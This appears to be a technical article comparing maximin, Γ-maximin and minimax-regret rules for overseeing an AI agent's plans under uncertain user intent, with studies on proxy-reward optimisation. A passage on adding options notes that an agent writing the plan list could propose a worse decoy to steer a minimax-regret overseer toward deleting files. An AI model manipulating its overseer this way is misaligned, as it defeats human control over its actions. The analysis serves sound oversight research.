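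r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²),

where E[proxy] is π's average proxy reward and χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy.

The second term penalises departing from the reference policy in ways that don't raise the proxy. If r is 1, the penalty disappears and the policy just maximises the proxy. The formula applies only to policies that keep to actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

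The resulting policy can be surprisingly risky. Suppose earlier agents deleted, archived and listed files equally often, the proxy is column A, and r is 0.5. The best policy by this formula deletes the files 60% of the time and archives them 40% of the time, which has an expected value of −22 under C. The guarantee still holds because C isn't in the set, as its correlation with A is about −0.89. B isn't in the set either, as its correlation with A is about 0.03.

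Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments, training only on the proxy. In the traffic environment, the proxy uses vehicle speed and the true reward uses commuting time. In the pandemic environment, the proxy leaves out political costs. The third environment involves controlling blood glucose. The fourth involves watering tomatoes in a small grid, where the proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The fifth involves training a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The main comparison is with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, which maximises the proxy minus a simpler penalty for departing from the reference policy.

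| Environment | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

A true reward of zero means doing as well as the reference policy. The max-min policy's true reward was about 25% lower than ORPO's in the traffic environment, 27% lower in the tomato environment and 35% lower in the language-model environment. It was higher in the other two. In one of those, the pandemic environment, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, so guarding against a misleading proxy increased true reward there.

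The worst-case columns leave out actions the reference policy never took, where losses have no limit. The max-min policies seem to have taken such actions less often. In the tomato environment, they did so on about 1 step in every 100,000, compared with 25 in every 100,000 for ORPO.

However, zero is also the reference policy's worst case, since every reward in the set gives that policy an average of zero. All five max-min policies have a worst case below zero. An overseer who followed maximin would therefore keep the reference policy, even though the max-min policies earned more true reward in every environment. The formula also implies that the best possible worst case is zero or higher, so training did not fully optimise the max-min objective.

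The results also depend heavily on r. In the tomato environment's original units, the reference policy earned 5.96. Training with r = 0.4 raised this to 8.24, but r = 0.1 gave only 0.13 and r = 0.9 gave 0.37. If r is too high, training relies too much on the proxy. A low r prepares the policy for extremely unfavourable rewards and can leave it far worse than the policy it started from. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of actions whose true reward is known, or minimising the largest regret over the possible values of r.

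They also tried a smaller set of reward functions, containing only weighted sums of known features such as speed and acceleration. In traffic, the policy trained on this set earned 16.46, almost as much as ORPO. Its worst case within the set was 0.20, above the reference policy's zero. But when they recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, including one missing from training, it fell to −0.12. Knowing more about the reward can greatly reduce the performance given up for a guarantee, as long as that knowledge is right.

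### Where the conservatism comes from

People often object that worst-case rules are too conservative. This covers several faults, which have different remedies.

Maximin uses only the lowest value in each row, so no gain elsewhere can make up for even a small drop in that value. If Archive were worth 1,000 under both A and B, the rule would still pick List, because List's lowest value is 5 points higher.

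Another drawback of maximin is that one implausible candidate can determine the choice. Maximin would pick Archive by a wide margin if C were not in the set, but including C makes it pick List, as if the user had certainly meant C. It picks List whether the overseer gives C a probability of one half or one in a thousand.

The overseer could delete C, but would then have no protection if C is true. A less drastic option is to keep implausible candidates but give them less influence. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) describes how Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened certainty-independence and obtained a wider family of rules that includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's as a special case. These rules add a penalty term to the expected value under each distribution before taking the minimum. The term is larger for less plausible distributions, so they are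 less likely to determine the result.

For example, we could add 20 points to every plan's value under C and nothing under A or B. The lowest values become −20 for Delete, 25 for Archive and 10 for List, so the rule picks Archive. Any handicap above 5 points has the same effect. If Archive were far more harmful under C, say worth −200, the rule would not pick it even with a 20-point handicap. This seems roughly right, because a remote possibility should matter more when the harm is greater. But the overseer has to justify the size of the handicap, which is about as hard as justifying a probability.

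A third complaint is that maximin favours doing nothing. Ambitious plans usually go badly under at least one candidate, while a plan that changes little has similar values under all of them. That is a good reason to prefer inaction only if inaction is harmless. Suppose the disk is nearly full, and tonight's backup of the company's accounts will fail unless the agent frees some space. List might then be worth −100 under A. The lowest values would be −40 for Delete, 5 for Archive and −100 for List, so maximin would pick Archive and rank Delete above List.

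Medicine has many cases like this, since leaving a patient untreated is also a decision. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, study how to choose a sequence of treatments from past records when something unrecorded, such as a brief flare-up of symptoms, may have affected both the treatment and the patient's next state. For each state and treatment, they find all the transition probabilities that fit the records and their causal assumptions. They then work backwards from the last stage, choosing the treatment with the highest worst-case expected outcome at each stage.

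Their bounds are sharp, meaning that some causal model consistent with the records attains each endpoint. The bounds' pessimism therefore reflects gaps in the evidence and not just a loose calculation. But if no patient in a given state ever received a particular treatment, every probability distribution over the next states fits the records, and maximin assumes the worst of those states. For that reason alone, maximin will usually rank a mediocre familiar treatment above a promising new one. In one of their synthetic examples, it ranks the treatment plans differently from a standard method that treats the recorded frequencies as correct.

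### A floor does not have to be maximised

The best-known attack on maximin comes from political philosophy. John Rawls argued that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose in the *original position*. Its main feature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, is a "veil of ignorance" that hides from people their own characteristics and social circumstances. Rawls thought people in this position should use maximin, and so choose the principles under which the worst-off do best.

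The economist John Harsanyi thought that following maximin was a serious mistake. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin, the person should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

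Part of the answer is that people have good statistics on plane crashes, and maximin is meant for cases without them. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 10 and a fatal crash −1,000,000, and the chance of a crash is at most 1 in 100,000. The lowest expected value of taking the Chicago job is then about 90, so under Γ-maximin the person should take the flight. Similarly, if an agent's command fails at a known rate, an overseer can include that rate in the plan's value under each candidate. The worst case then covers only the uncertainty for which there are no good numbers.

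This doesn't fully answer Harsanyi, because an overseer may be confident that C is very unlikely without having any statistics about it. Rawls himself recommended maximin only when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is good enough that they care little about getting more, and the alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept. In later work he gave most weight to the last two conditions.

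In the file example, these conditions support rejecting Delete if losing the files would be intolerable. They don't support choosing List over Archive, because Archive's worst value of 5 is tolerable and a user who wanted disk space would care a great deal about the difference between 10 and 70.

This suggests that an overseer could better use the worst case to set a floor than to make the minimum as high as possible. A floor of 5 rules out Delete, and the overseer can then choose between Archive and List on other grounds, such as their average values, which favour Archive. Users keep the protection they most need without giving up 60 points to raise the minimum from 5 to 10.

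Even with a floor, the overseer has to decide which candidates are likely enough to include in the set. If the set includes the possibility that a court needs the files, Archive falls below any reasonable floor.

### What partial probabilities change

An overseer who can say even a little about probabilities can soften maximin considerably. Suppose the probability of A, written p, is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and B and C share the rest equally. The expected values are:

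- **Delete:** 120p − 20, which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 28.
- **Archive:** 37.5p + 32.5, which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 47.5.
- **List:** 15 − 5p, which is lowest at p = 0.8, where it equals 11.

Γ-maximin therefore picks Archive. Delete also overtakes List, because C now has a probability of at most 0.3.

Much weaker information would also change the choice from List to Archive. If the overseer says only that C's probability is at most 0.9, and nothing about how A and B divide the rest, Archive's lowest expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5, while List's is still 10. Maximin therefore selects List only if the overseer allows for the possibility that the user almost certainly wanted a list, which few overseers would defend for a request to "clean up" some files.

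The calculation remains manageable for larger problems. If the overseer states bounds on a finite number of expected values, a computer can find a plan's lowest expected value efficiently by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021, *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*). Statements such as "A is at least as likely as B" fit this form. The basic method solves one program per plan and picks the plan with the highest result. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) extends the worst-case approach to repeated decisions, where the agent has to learn which credal sets apply.

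The overseer gives up some protection in return. Archive guarantees 47.5 only on average, and a user who wanted a list still gets 5. The guarantee also fails if the bounds are wrong, for instance because most people who send this request want a list.

Γ-maximin also behaves like maximin in some ways. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens, another pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and a third pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads. Three other options have minimum expected values too low to affect the choice. Γ-maximin picks the constant 2.35, because the expected value of the next best option, which pays 3 or 2, could be as low as 2.28. Yet the bet on tails has a higher expected value than 2.35 if the probability of heads is below 0.41, and the option that pays 3 or 2 does if it is above 0.35. These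 ranges overlap, so whatever the true probability is, at least one option the overseer rejected has a higher expected value.

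## Minimax regret and what a regret bound leaves unprotected

Maximin picks List in the file example because List's lowest value is 10. The rule does not count the 90 points that a user who wanted disk space would miss out on. Minimax regret compares plans by this kind of loss.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* defines the rule in three stages. Regan and Boutilier wrote it for sets of reward functions, but it works for any candidate set:

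1. The regret of plan π under candidate θ is R(π, θ) = [max over π′ of v(π′, θ)] − v(π, θ).
2. The largest regret of π is MR(π) = max over θ in Θ of R(π, θ).
3. Minimax regret chooses the plan with the smallest MR(π).

| Plan | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Archive | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| List | 90 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

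Minimax regret selects Archive, with a bound of 30. Unlike a worst-case value, this bound guarantees that no other plan would have beaten Archive by more than 30 points, whichever candidate is true. Averaging over a prior gives no such bound.

An overseer with a credal set can minimise the largest *expected* regret instead. In the last section's example, A had a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and B and C shared the rest equally. The largest expected regrets are 36 for Delete, 25.5 for Archive and 77 for List. With a single distribution, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value, because the average of the best values in each column is the same whichever plan the overseer picks.

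Planners often use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe how Britain's National Grid applies it each year to decide which reinforcements to the electricity network to start. The rule appeals partly because nobody has to defend a probability for each possible future, which matters when a public decision can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail.

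### When regret and the worst case agree

Let v*(θ) be the best value any plan can reach under θ, and suppose this is the same number c for every candidate. The largest regret of a plan is then

MR(π) = max over θ of [c − v(π, θ)] = c − min over θ of v(π, θ).

A plan with a higher worst-case value therefore always has a lower maximum regret, and the two rules rank all plans identically. They can disagree only when the best achievable result differs between candidates.

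In the file table, the best values are 100, 60 and 20. If we add 40 to every entry in column B and 80 to every entry in column C, all three best values become 100. Each plan's lowest value is then 40 for Delete, 70 for Archive and 10 for List, so maximin picks Archive, as minimax regret does. The regrets don't change, because adding a constant to a column raises the best plan's value as much as every other plan's.

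This is useful when the constants are large and hard to estimate. Anderson and Zachary give the example of deciding how much electricity generation to build when British homes may or may not switch to hydrogen heating. A switch would require expensive hydrogen infrastructure however much generation anyone builds. That cost could determine the decision under a worst-case rule, but it cancels out under a regret rule. A regret rule also gives little weight to an intention under which every plan does about equally badly, since that intention gives the overseer little reason to prefer one plan to another.

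Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost, the best possible rule on this measure, would give 0.325. Minimax regret therefore avoids most of the extra cost of the worst-case rule in these problems, but they contain no rare disasters, which are the main reason for caution.

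### Succeeding wherever success is possible

A stronger argument for regret applies to tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that minimax regret chooses a plan that succeeds under every candidate where success is possible, provided that:

- every outcome is either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure;
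- the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of values among successes, and also larger than the spread among failures;
- at least one plan succeeds under every candidate where any plan can.

To prove this, let G be the gap and take the plan that succeeds wherever possible. This plan and the best plan both succeed where success is possible and both fail where it isn't, so the first plan's regret is always less than G. Any plan that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least G there, so it can't minimise the maximum regret.

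Neither maximin nor averaging has this property. In one of their examples, one plan is worth 0 under both candidates, and another is worth 100 under one and −1 under the other. Maximin selects the first plan, giving up the only possible success to avoid a possible loss of 1. In another example, one plan is worth 75 under all five candidates and always succeeds. Each of five rival plans averages 80 when the candidates are equally probable, for example by scoring 100 under four candidates and failing under the fifth. Maximising the average therefore selects a rival. Changing the prior doesn't help, because at least one rival averages 80 or more under any distribution.

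The conditions leave out many of the cases an overseer worries about. If one failed clean-up wastes an hour and another destroys the company's accounts, for example, the spread among failures exceeds the gap and the proof no longer works. The last condition also requires a single plan that suits every intention. In the file example, a user who wanted a list gets 20 from List and 5 from Archive. If we count only 20 as a success under C, no plan succeeds under all three candidates.

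### Finding the plan

With three plans, we can work out every regret by hand. An agent usually has far too many policies for that. Regan and Boutilier describe each policy by its *visitation frequencies*: how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. Writing f for the chosen policy's frequencies, g for a rival's and r for a reward function, they look for the f that allows the smallest δ with

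r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every rival g and every r in the set.

This is a linear program, but it has a constraint for every pair of rival and reward function, which usually means infinitely many. Regan and Boutilier therefore generate constraints as they need them:

1. Solve the program with only a few constraints.
2. Find the rival and the reward function that give the resulting policy its largest regret.
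3. If that regret is no more than δ, stop. Otherwise add the pair as a new constraint and go back to step 1.

We can run this search on the file table, allowing the agent to choose between plans at random. With only candidate A, the program returns Delete, with δ = 0, but Delete's largest regret is 60, under both B and C. After we add B, the program returns a mixture of two-thirds Archive and one-third Delete, with δ = 20, but this mixture has a regret of 30 under C. After we add C, it returns 80% Archive and 20% Delete, with δ = 24. No candidate gives this mixture a regret above 24, so the search ends.

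Step 2 takes the most computation. When the set contains infinitely many reward functions, it requires a search over reward functions and rival policies together, which Regan and Boutilier turn into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. The step is easy if the overseer has a short list of candidate reward functions and knows what each action causes. The overseer finds the best policy under each candidate once and needs only one constraint per candidate.

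Dynamic programming, the standard way to plan over many steps, works backwards and solves each step separately. Regan and Boutilier avoid it because it would let an imaginary adversary choose a new reward function at every step, although the user has the same intention throughout. An example from Anderson and Zachary shows how deciding separately can increase the largest regret. Each of two identical projects has a regret of 3 if it goes ahead and scenario A is true, and a regret of 4 if it doesn't go ahead and scenario B is true. Somebody who considers each project separately approves both, because 3 is less than 4. But if A is true, the two regrets add up to 6. Approving just one project gives a regret of 3 under A and 4 under B, so the largest regret is 4. Maximin has the same problem when decisions are made separately, and so does an overseer who reviews an agent's actions one at a time.

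Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, write a policy's regret in each state as the loss from taking the current action and then acting optimally, plus the expected regret from the next state onwards. Solving this backwards gives the exact answer if the uncertainty at each step is independent of the uncertainty at every other step, because an adversary then gains nothing by changing its choice between steps. If the steps share an unknown, such as a user's intention, the method overstates the largest regret and may choose a policy that is too cautious. As a compromise, they let the adversary change its choice only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute.

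*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that when candidates differ in what actions cause, finding even one best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, in which many clauses must be made true at once, into a regret problem. The policy sets each variable to true or false, and each candidate world tests one clause. A policy with zero regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

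Their search algorithm is still practical on moderate problems. With a five-minute limit, it found the best single policy and proved it optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an older exact method. Lutz and colleagues also consider preparing several policies and choosing between them once the true candidate is known. The second policy consistently reduced regret more than any later one, and it eliminated regret on two kinds of problem. In the file example, the best pair is Delete and Archive, which halves the largest regret from 30 to 15. The remaining regret of 15 occurs when the user wanted a list. These reductions depend on finding out what the user meant before the agent acts.

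### An extra plan can change the choice

Suppose the agent proposes a fourth plan that wipes the whole disk partition. This reckless plan is worth 150 under A, −50 under B and −100 under C. The best value under A rises from 100 to 150, and the regrets become:

| Plan | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Archive | 80 | 0 | 15 | 80 |
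| List | 140 | 50 | 0 | 140 |
| Reckless | 0 | 110 | 120 | 120 |

Minimax regret now picks Delete. Including the new plan, which the overseer has rejected, has changed the decision from archiving the files to destroying them. Maximin still picks List, because a plan's lowest value doesn't depend on which other plans are available.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to reversals like this. If Delete is the right choice from four plans, it should still be the right choice after we cross out one of the other three. The problem arises with credal sets as well as bare candidate sets. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, is no longer indifferent between the other two.

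Such reversals are easy to produce. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a plan is the only best one under some candidate, adding a single well-chosen option can make it the minimax regret choice. In the file example, this applies to every plan. To make List the choice, we can add an option worth 200 under C and −500 under A and B. The largest regrets become 240 for Delete, 195 for Archive, 180 for List and 600 for the new option. The new option's high value under C gives each original plan its largest regret there, which favours List because it was already the best plan under C.

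Anderson and Zachary worry about firms that submit artificial projects to influence a planner. An overseer has a similar worry if the agent writes the list of plans, since an agent that favours Delete could get it approved by also proposing something worse. A plan generator that happens to produce extreme options will have the same effect, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

Minimax regret can also produce a cycle when plans are compared in pairs. Suppose three plans are worth (2, 1, −3), (−1, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 0) under three candidates. Pairwise minimax regret ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. An overseer who eliminates plans two at a time could therefore end up with any of them, depending on the order of comparison.

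The main reply to Chernoff is that only certain additions matter. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, and other economists derive minimax regret from principles that replace Chernoff's condition with a weaker one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. If, under each candidate, some original plan is at least as good as every added plan, the additions can't change which original plans the rule chooses, unless it chooses only new ones. A plan that is worse than Archive under every candidate can't affect the choice at all. *Maximin Safety* points out that the condition rules out the *decoy effect*, in which a seller makes one product more attractive by displaying a clearly inferior version of it.

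The reckless plan matters because it would have been the best plan under A. Someone defending the rule can say the plan is relevant because it shows that a user who wanted disk space could have had 150, and Archive's 70 is further from that than it was from 100. This seems reasonable if the plan is a real option. It is much less convincing if the overseer would never approve the plan because of what it does under C, since a result the user could never have had is a poor standard for judging Archive.

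Maximin avoids this problem but has another. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that maximin violates the full independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires the ranking of two plans to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with any third plan. Suppose that, whatever the agent plans, there is an even chance that a colleague will deal with the folder first, with results worth 0, 0 and 50 under A, B and C. The lowest expected values are now 0 for Delete, 27.5 for Archive and 5 for List, so maximin switches from List to Archive. Minimax regret keeps its ranking because every regret halves. An overseer choosing between the two rules therefore has to accept sensitivity either to other plans or to unrelated events.

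Anderson and Zachary consider rules that choose among three or more options by minimising a continuous function of the regrets that never rewards higher regret. They prove that if other options can't affect how such a rule ranks two plans, the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some probability distribution. So an overseer who wants to use ordinary regrets without being influenced by rejected plans is in effect choosing a prior, whichever of these rules they use. Stoye reasons in the other direction and treats choices that depend on rejected options as a sign that the chooser perceives ambiguity.

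One way to limit the damage is to compare each plan with the median plan under each candidate, rather than the best. Anderson and Zachary find that a single extreme option then has much less influence, though several could still move the median. In the file example, this version picks Archive both before and after the reckless plan is added. The overseer could also fix the comparison plans before seeing the agent's proposals, and include only plans it would be willing to approve. Rejected proposals then can't affect the comparison, but someone has to justify the list.

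### Comparing losses across intentions

Minimax regret also depends on how the overseer measures losses under different intentions. Suppose we multiply every value under C by 10, so that Delete, Archive and List are worth −400, 50 and 200. This doesn't change which plan is best under C, or how strongly a user with that intention prefers one plan relative to another. But the choices change:

| Plan | Lowest value | Largest regret |
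|---|---|---|
| Delete | −400 | 600 |
| Archive | 50 | 150 |
| List | 10 | 90 |

Minimax regret now picks List and maximin picks Archive, the reverse of their original choices. Maximin switches once the factor is above 2, because Archive's value under C then exceeds 10. Minimax regret switches once the factor is above 6, because Archive's regret under C then exceeds List's regret of 90 under A.

Maximin depends only on the order of the levels, while regret depends on the differences between them, so to use regret the overseer has to know whether losing 15 points under C is worse than losing 30 under A. Regret doesn't require the columns to share a common zero, as we saw when we added constants to them.

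The uncertain scale of candidates inferred from behaviour therefore makes regret hard to calculate, but the missing zero point does not. If the overseer mistakes a person's careless choices for indifference, it will underestimate that person's losses and give their intention too little influence.

An error in a single large number can also matter more under minimax regret than under maximin. If Delete were worth 1,000 under A instead of 100, the largest regrets would be 60 for Delete, 930 for Archive and 990 for List, so minimax regret would pick Delete. Maximin would still pick List, since the changed number isn't the lowest in its row. Someone who exaggerates how much a user could gain from a risky plan can therefore make minimax regret pick it.

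A common fix is to rescale each column so that its best plan is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. The largest regrets in the original table become 1 for Delete, a third for Archive and 1 for List, and multiplying column C by 10 no longer has any effect. But rescaling assumes that every intention has equal stakes, so a user who would be mildly annoyed by the wrong file format counts as much as one who would lose years of work. The choice also still depends on which other plans are in the table. With the reckless plan included, Delete's largest rescaled regret is about 0.55 and Archive's is about 0.57, so minimax regret still chooses Delete.

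Axioms can't settle this either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that John Milnor's axioms for maximin single out the rule only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, a rule that ignores those states can also satisfy the axioms. They found a similar dependence for minimax regret. An overseer can therefore rely on these axioms only after putting the intentions on comparable scales.

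### Low regret does not set a floor

The search on the file table ended with a mixture of 80% Archive and 20% Delete. This reduces the largest expected regret from 30 to 24, because occasional deletion benefits users who wanted disk space. But the expected value under C falls from 5 to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−40) = −4, and one in five users who wanted only a list would lose their files. When also allowed to randomise, maximin mixed List with a little Archive and never used Delete.

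Randomising often reduces the largest regret, and Rigter and colleagues note that it is necessary in general. But the 24 is an average over the random draw, and once the agent has drawn Delete, the regret can be 60. Lutz and colleagues allow only deterministic policies, mainly to keep the search manageable. An overseer could do the same for safety, which in this example would raise the largest average regret by 6 points.

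Even without randomising, a regret bound says how close a plan comes to the best available plan, which may itself be terrible. If the largest regret is δ, then for every candidate

v(π, θ) ≥ v*(θ) − δ.

The lowest of the best values in the file table is 20, so Archive's regret bound of 30 guarantees only that its value is at least −10. Archive's worst value is actually 5, but the overseer learns this from Archive's row, not from the bound.

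The example can be extended with intention D, the earlier possibility that a court may need the files, under which even listing them does harm. Under D, Delete is worth −210, Archive −200 and List −190, so their regrets are only 20, 10 and 0. Minimax regret still picks Archive, whose largest regret across all the intentions is 30. A certificate giving only that number would look reassuring, even though Archive could do 200 points of damage.

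The calculation left out the option of refusing. If we add a plan that does nothing and is worth 0 under every candidate, Archive's regret under D becomes 200. The largest regrets are then 210 for Delete, 200 for Archive, 190 for List and 100 for doing nothing, so under the rule the overseer refuses every proposal. Here it helps the overseer that regret depends on the other available plans. When a harmless refusal is available, the best value is never below 0, so a regret bound of δ guarantees a value of at least −δ. This minimum is often low, and the guarantee no longer holds if refusing is itself harmful. An overseer who needs a higher minimum has to impose it separately.

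### Regret over time and the worst moment

The value of a plan that runs for a long time is often a total, and a total can hide one very bad moment. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies this in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. A controller tries to keep a number x, such as a machine's distance from its correct position, close to zero. At each step,

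xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where u is the controller's correction and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The number a is constant but unknown, and can be anything from −Δ to Δ. The system starts at x = 0. Ho asks how small a controller can keep the *peak*, the largest distance from zero that x ever reaches, when an adversary chooses both a and the disturbances. The answer is exactly 1 + Δ.

No controller can do better. The adversary first uses a disturbance to push x to a distance of at least 1. This gives the controller no information about a, because a was multiplying zero. The controller must then choose its correction without knowing whether a is positive or negative. The adversary picks a = Δ or a = −Δ, whichever pushes x in the same direction as the correction, and adds another disturbance of size 1 in that direction. The distance is now at least Δ + 1.

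The best controller tracks every value of a that fits what it has observed, and acts as if the midpoint of that range were correct. Its error about a is then at most half the width of the range. One observation narrows a to a range of width 2/|x|, so larger values of |x| determine a more precisely. Ho proves that the width of the range multiplied by |x| never exceeds 2Δ. At the next step, |x| is at most half of that product plus the disturbance, so it cannot exceed Δ + 1. If Δ is 5, the worst peak is 6. By the time the adversary has forced x that far, the controller knows a exactly and can keep x within 1 from then on.

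This controller never experiments to learn about a. An initial experimental correction of size η would raise the worst peak to 1 + (1 + η)Δ, because the unknown a could magnify the correction before the controller had learned anything from it.

This optimal controller can look bad when judged by cumulative regret. Suppose the cost at each step is |x|, and regret is the total cost minus that of a controller that knows a. Let a be 1, and let a single disturbance push x to 1/(Δ + 1). This value of x is too small to rule out any value of a, so the midpoint stays at zero and the controller makes no correction. With Δ = 5, x stays at 1/6 forever, whereas a controller that knew a would remove the error immediately. After 601 steps, the optimal controller has a regret of 100, which keeps growing by 1/6 per step, although x has never been further than 1/6 from zero.

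Ho compares the optimal controller with one that makes larger and larger experiments at longer and longer intervals. The second controller's regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of time, so its regret guarantee is better over a long enough run. But its peak has no limit, because each experiment pushes x further than the last. An overseer who compared only regret guarantees would approve this unsafe controller and reject the one with the best possible peak. If regret instead counts the steps on which x is more than slightly above 1, the ranking reverses, because the optimal controller makes only a limited number of such mistakes. The exact results are for a single number x, and the exact value in higher dimensions is still unknown.

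The rankings differ because the cumulative cost lets many good steps make up for one disastrous step, not because regret compares a controller with the best one available. Ho also proves that a controller that knows a can keep the worst peak to 1, whatever a is. The best attainable peak is therefore the same under every candidate, and by the earlier proof, regret measured on the peak ranks controllers exactly as the worst-case peak does. Before relying on a regret bound, an overseer needs to know whether it is calculated from totals, and whether a single bad step could do harm that later good steps can't repair.

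## Experiments that compare worst-case, regret and average-case training

The examples so far were small enough to solve exactly. A learning algorithm that trains a policy only approximates its objective, and the approximation may matter more than the choice of rule. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about how the rules behave in training and simulation. The studies differ in what the agent doesn't know, and this has a large effect on which rule does well.

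### An unreliable reward

Wang and colleagues compared the worst-case and regret rules. Their candidate set was the ball of reward functions within δ of a learned proxy r̂. Let rᵢ be the reward of response i under a given candidate, and πᵢ the probability that the model gives that response. The model's expected reward is then Σ πᵢrᵢ, and its regret is [max over i of rᵢ] − Σ πᵢrᵢ. The worst-case objective maximises the lowest expected reward over the ball, and the regret objective minimises the largest regret over the ball.

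For a single prompt, both have a short formula. Imagine an adversary who can change the proxy rewards by δ points in total. To lower the model's value, the adversary takes all δ points from the response the model gives most often, so the lowest value is

Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ · [max over i of πᵢ].

To raise the model's regret, the adversary adds all δ points to a single response i. A rival that always gives this response gains δ, while the model gains only δπᵢ. The largest regret is therefore

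δ + [max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)] − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ.

It is large when the model neglects a response that the proxy rates highly.

Suppose δ is 50 and the proxy in the file example is column A, so Delete, Archive and List score 100, 70 and 10.

| Policy | Proxy value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Delete | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 80% Delete, 20% Archive | 94 | 54 | 16 |
| 50% Delete, 50% Archive | 85 | 60 | 40 |

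The 80–20 mixture minimises worst-case regret, and the even split maximises worst-case value. The even split gives Delete and Archive the same probability, although the proxy ranks Delete higher. This is typical, because a policy can always achieve the highest worst-case value by dividing its probability equally among some number of top-ranked responses. The regret policy also spreads its probability, but it puts more on the top-ranked response.

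Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks responses in the same order as the proxy, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy with the same δ, however much the sizes of the rewards differ. They show this by comparing the total probability that each policy gives to the best response, the best two, and so on. The regret policy's total is never lower, so its average true reward can't be lower.

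The condition is demanding, though. If the ranking is right, a model that always gives the top response does at least as well as either robust policy, so hedging is unnecessary. In the example, suppose Delete is really worth 50, which is within the allowed distance of the proxy. Archive is then the best plan, and the even split earns 60 while the regret policy earns 54.

The theorem therefore leaves open which objective does better with a proxy that gets some rankings wrong. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from a public set of conversations with AI assistants. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger "gold" reward model represented the true reward. The two reward models gave the same ranking for 85.7% of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

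Two standard methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximise the proxy. GRPO reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt, while PPO compares each score with a learned prediction. They also serve as the average-case methods in this comparison, because the average of any distribution of rewards centred on the proxy is the proxy itself.

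| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, best version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, "hard" version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

These are improvements over the starting model, averaged over five runs. The worst-case method reached about the same proxy reward as the best regret method and moved about as far from the starting model, but it gained little more than half as much gold reward. So its poor result doesn't come from changing the model less.

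The regret method keeps GRPO and adds a bonus for responses that score highly on the proxy but that the model rarely gives. The best version beat ordinary training. It spreads the bonus over the 16 responses sampled for each prompt and increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point. The hard version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did worse than both GRPO and PPO.

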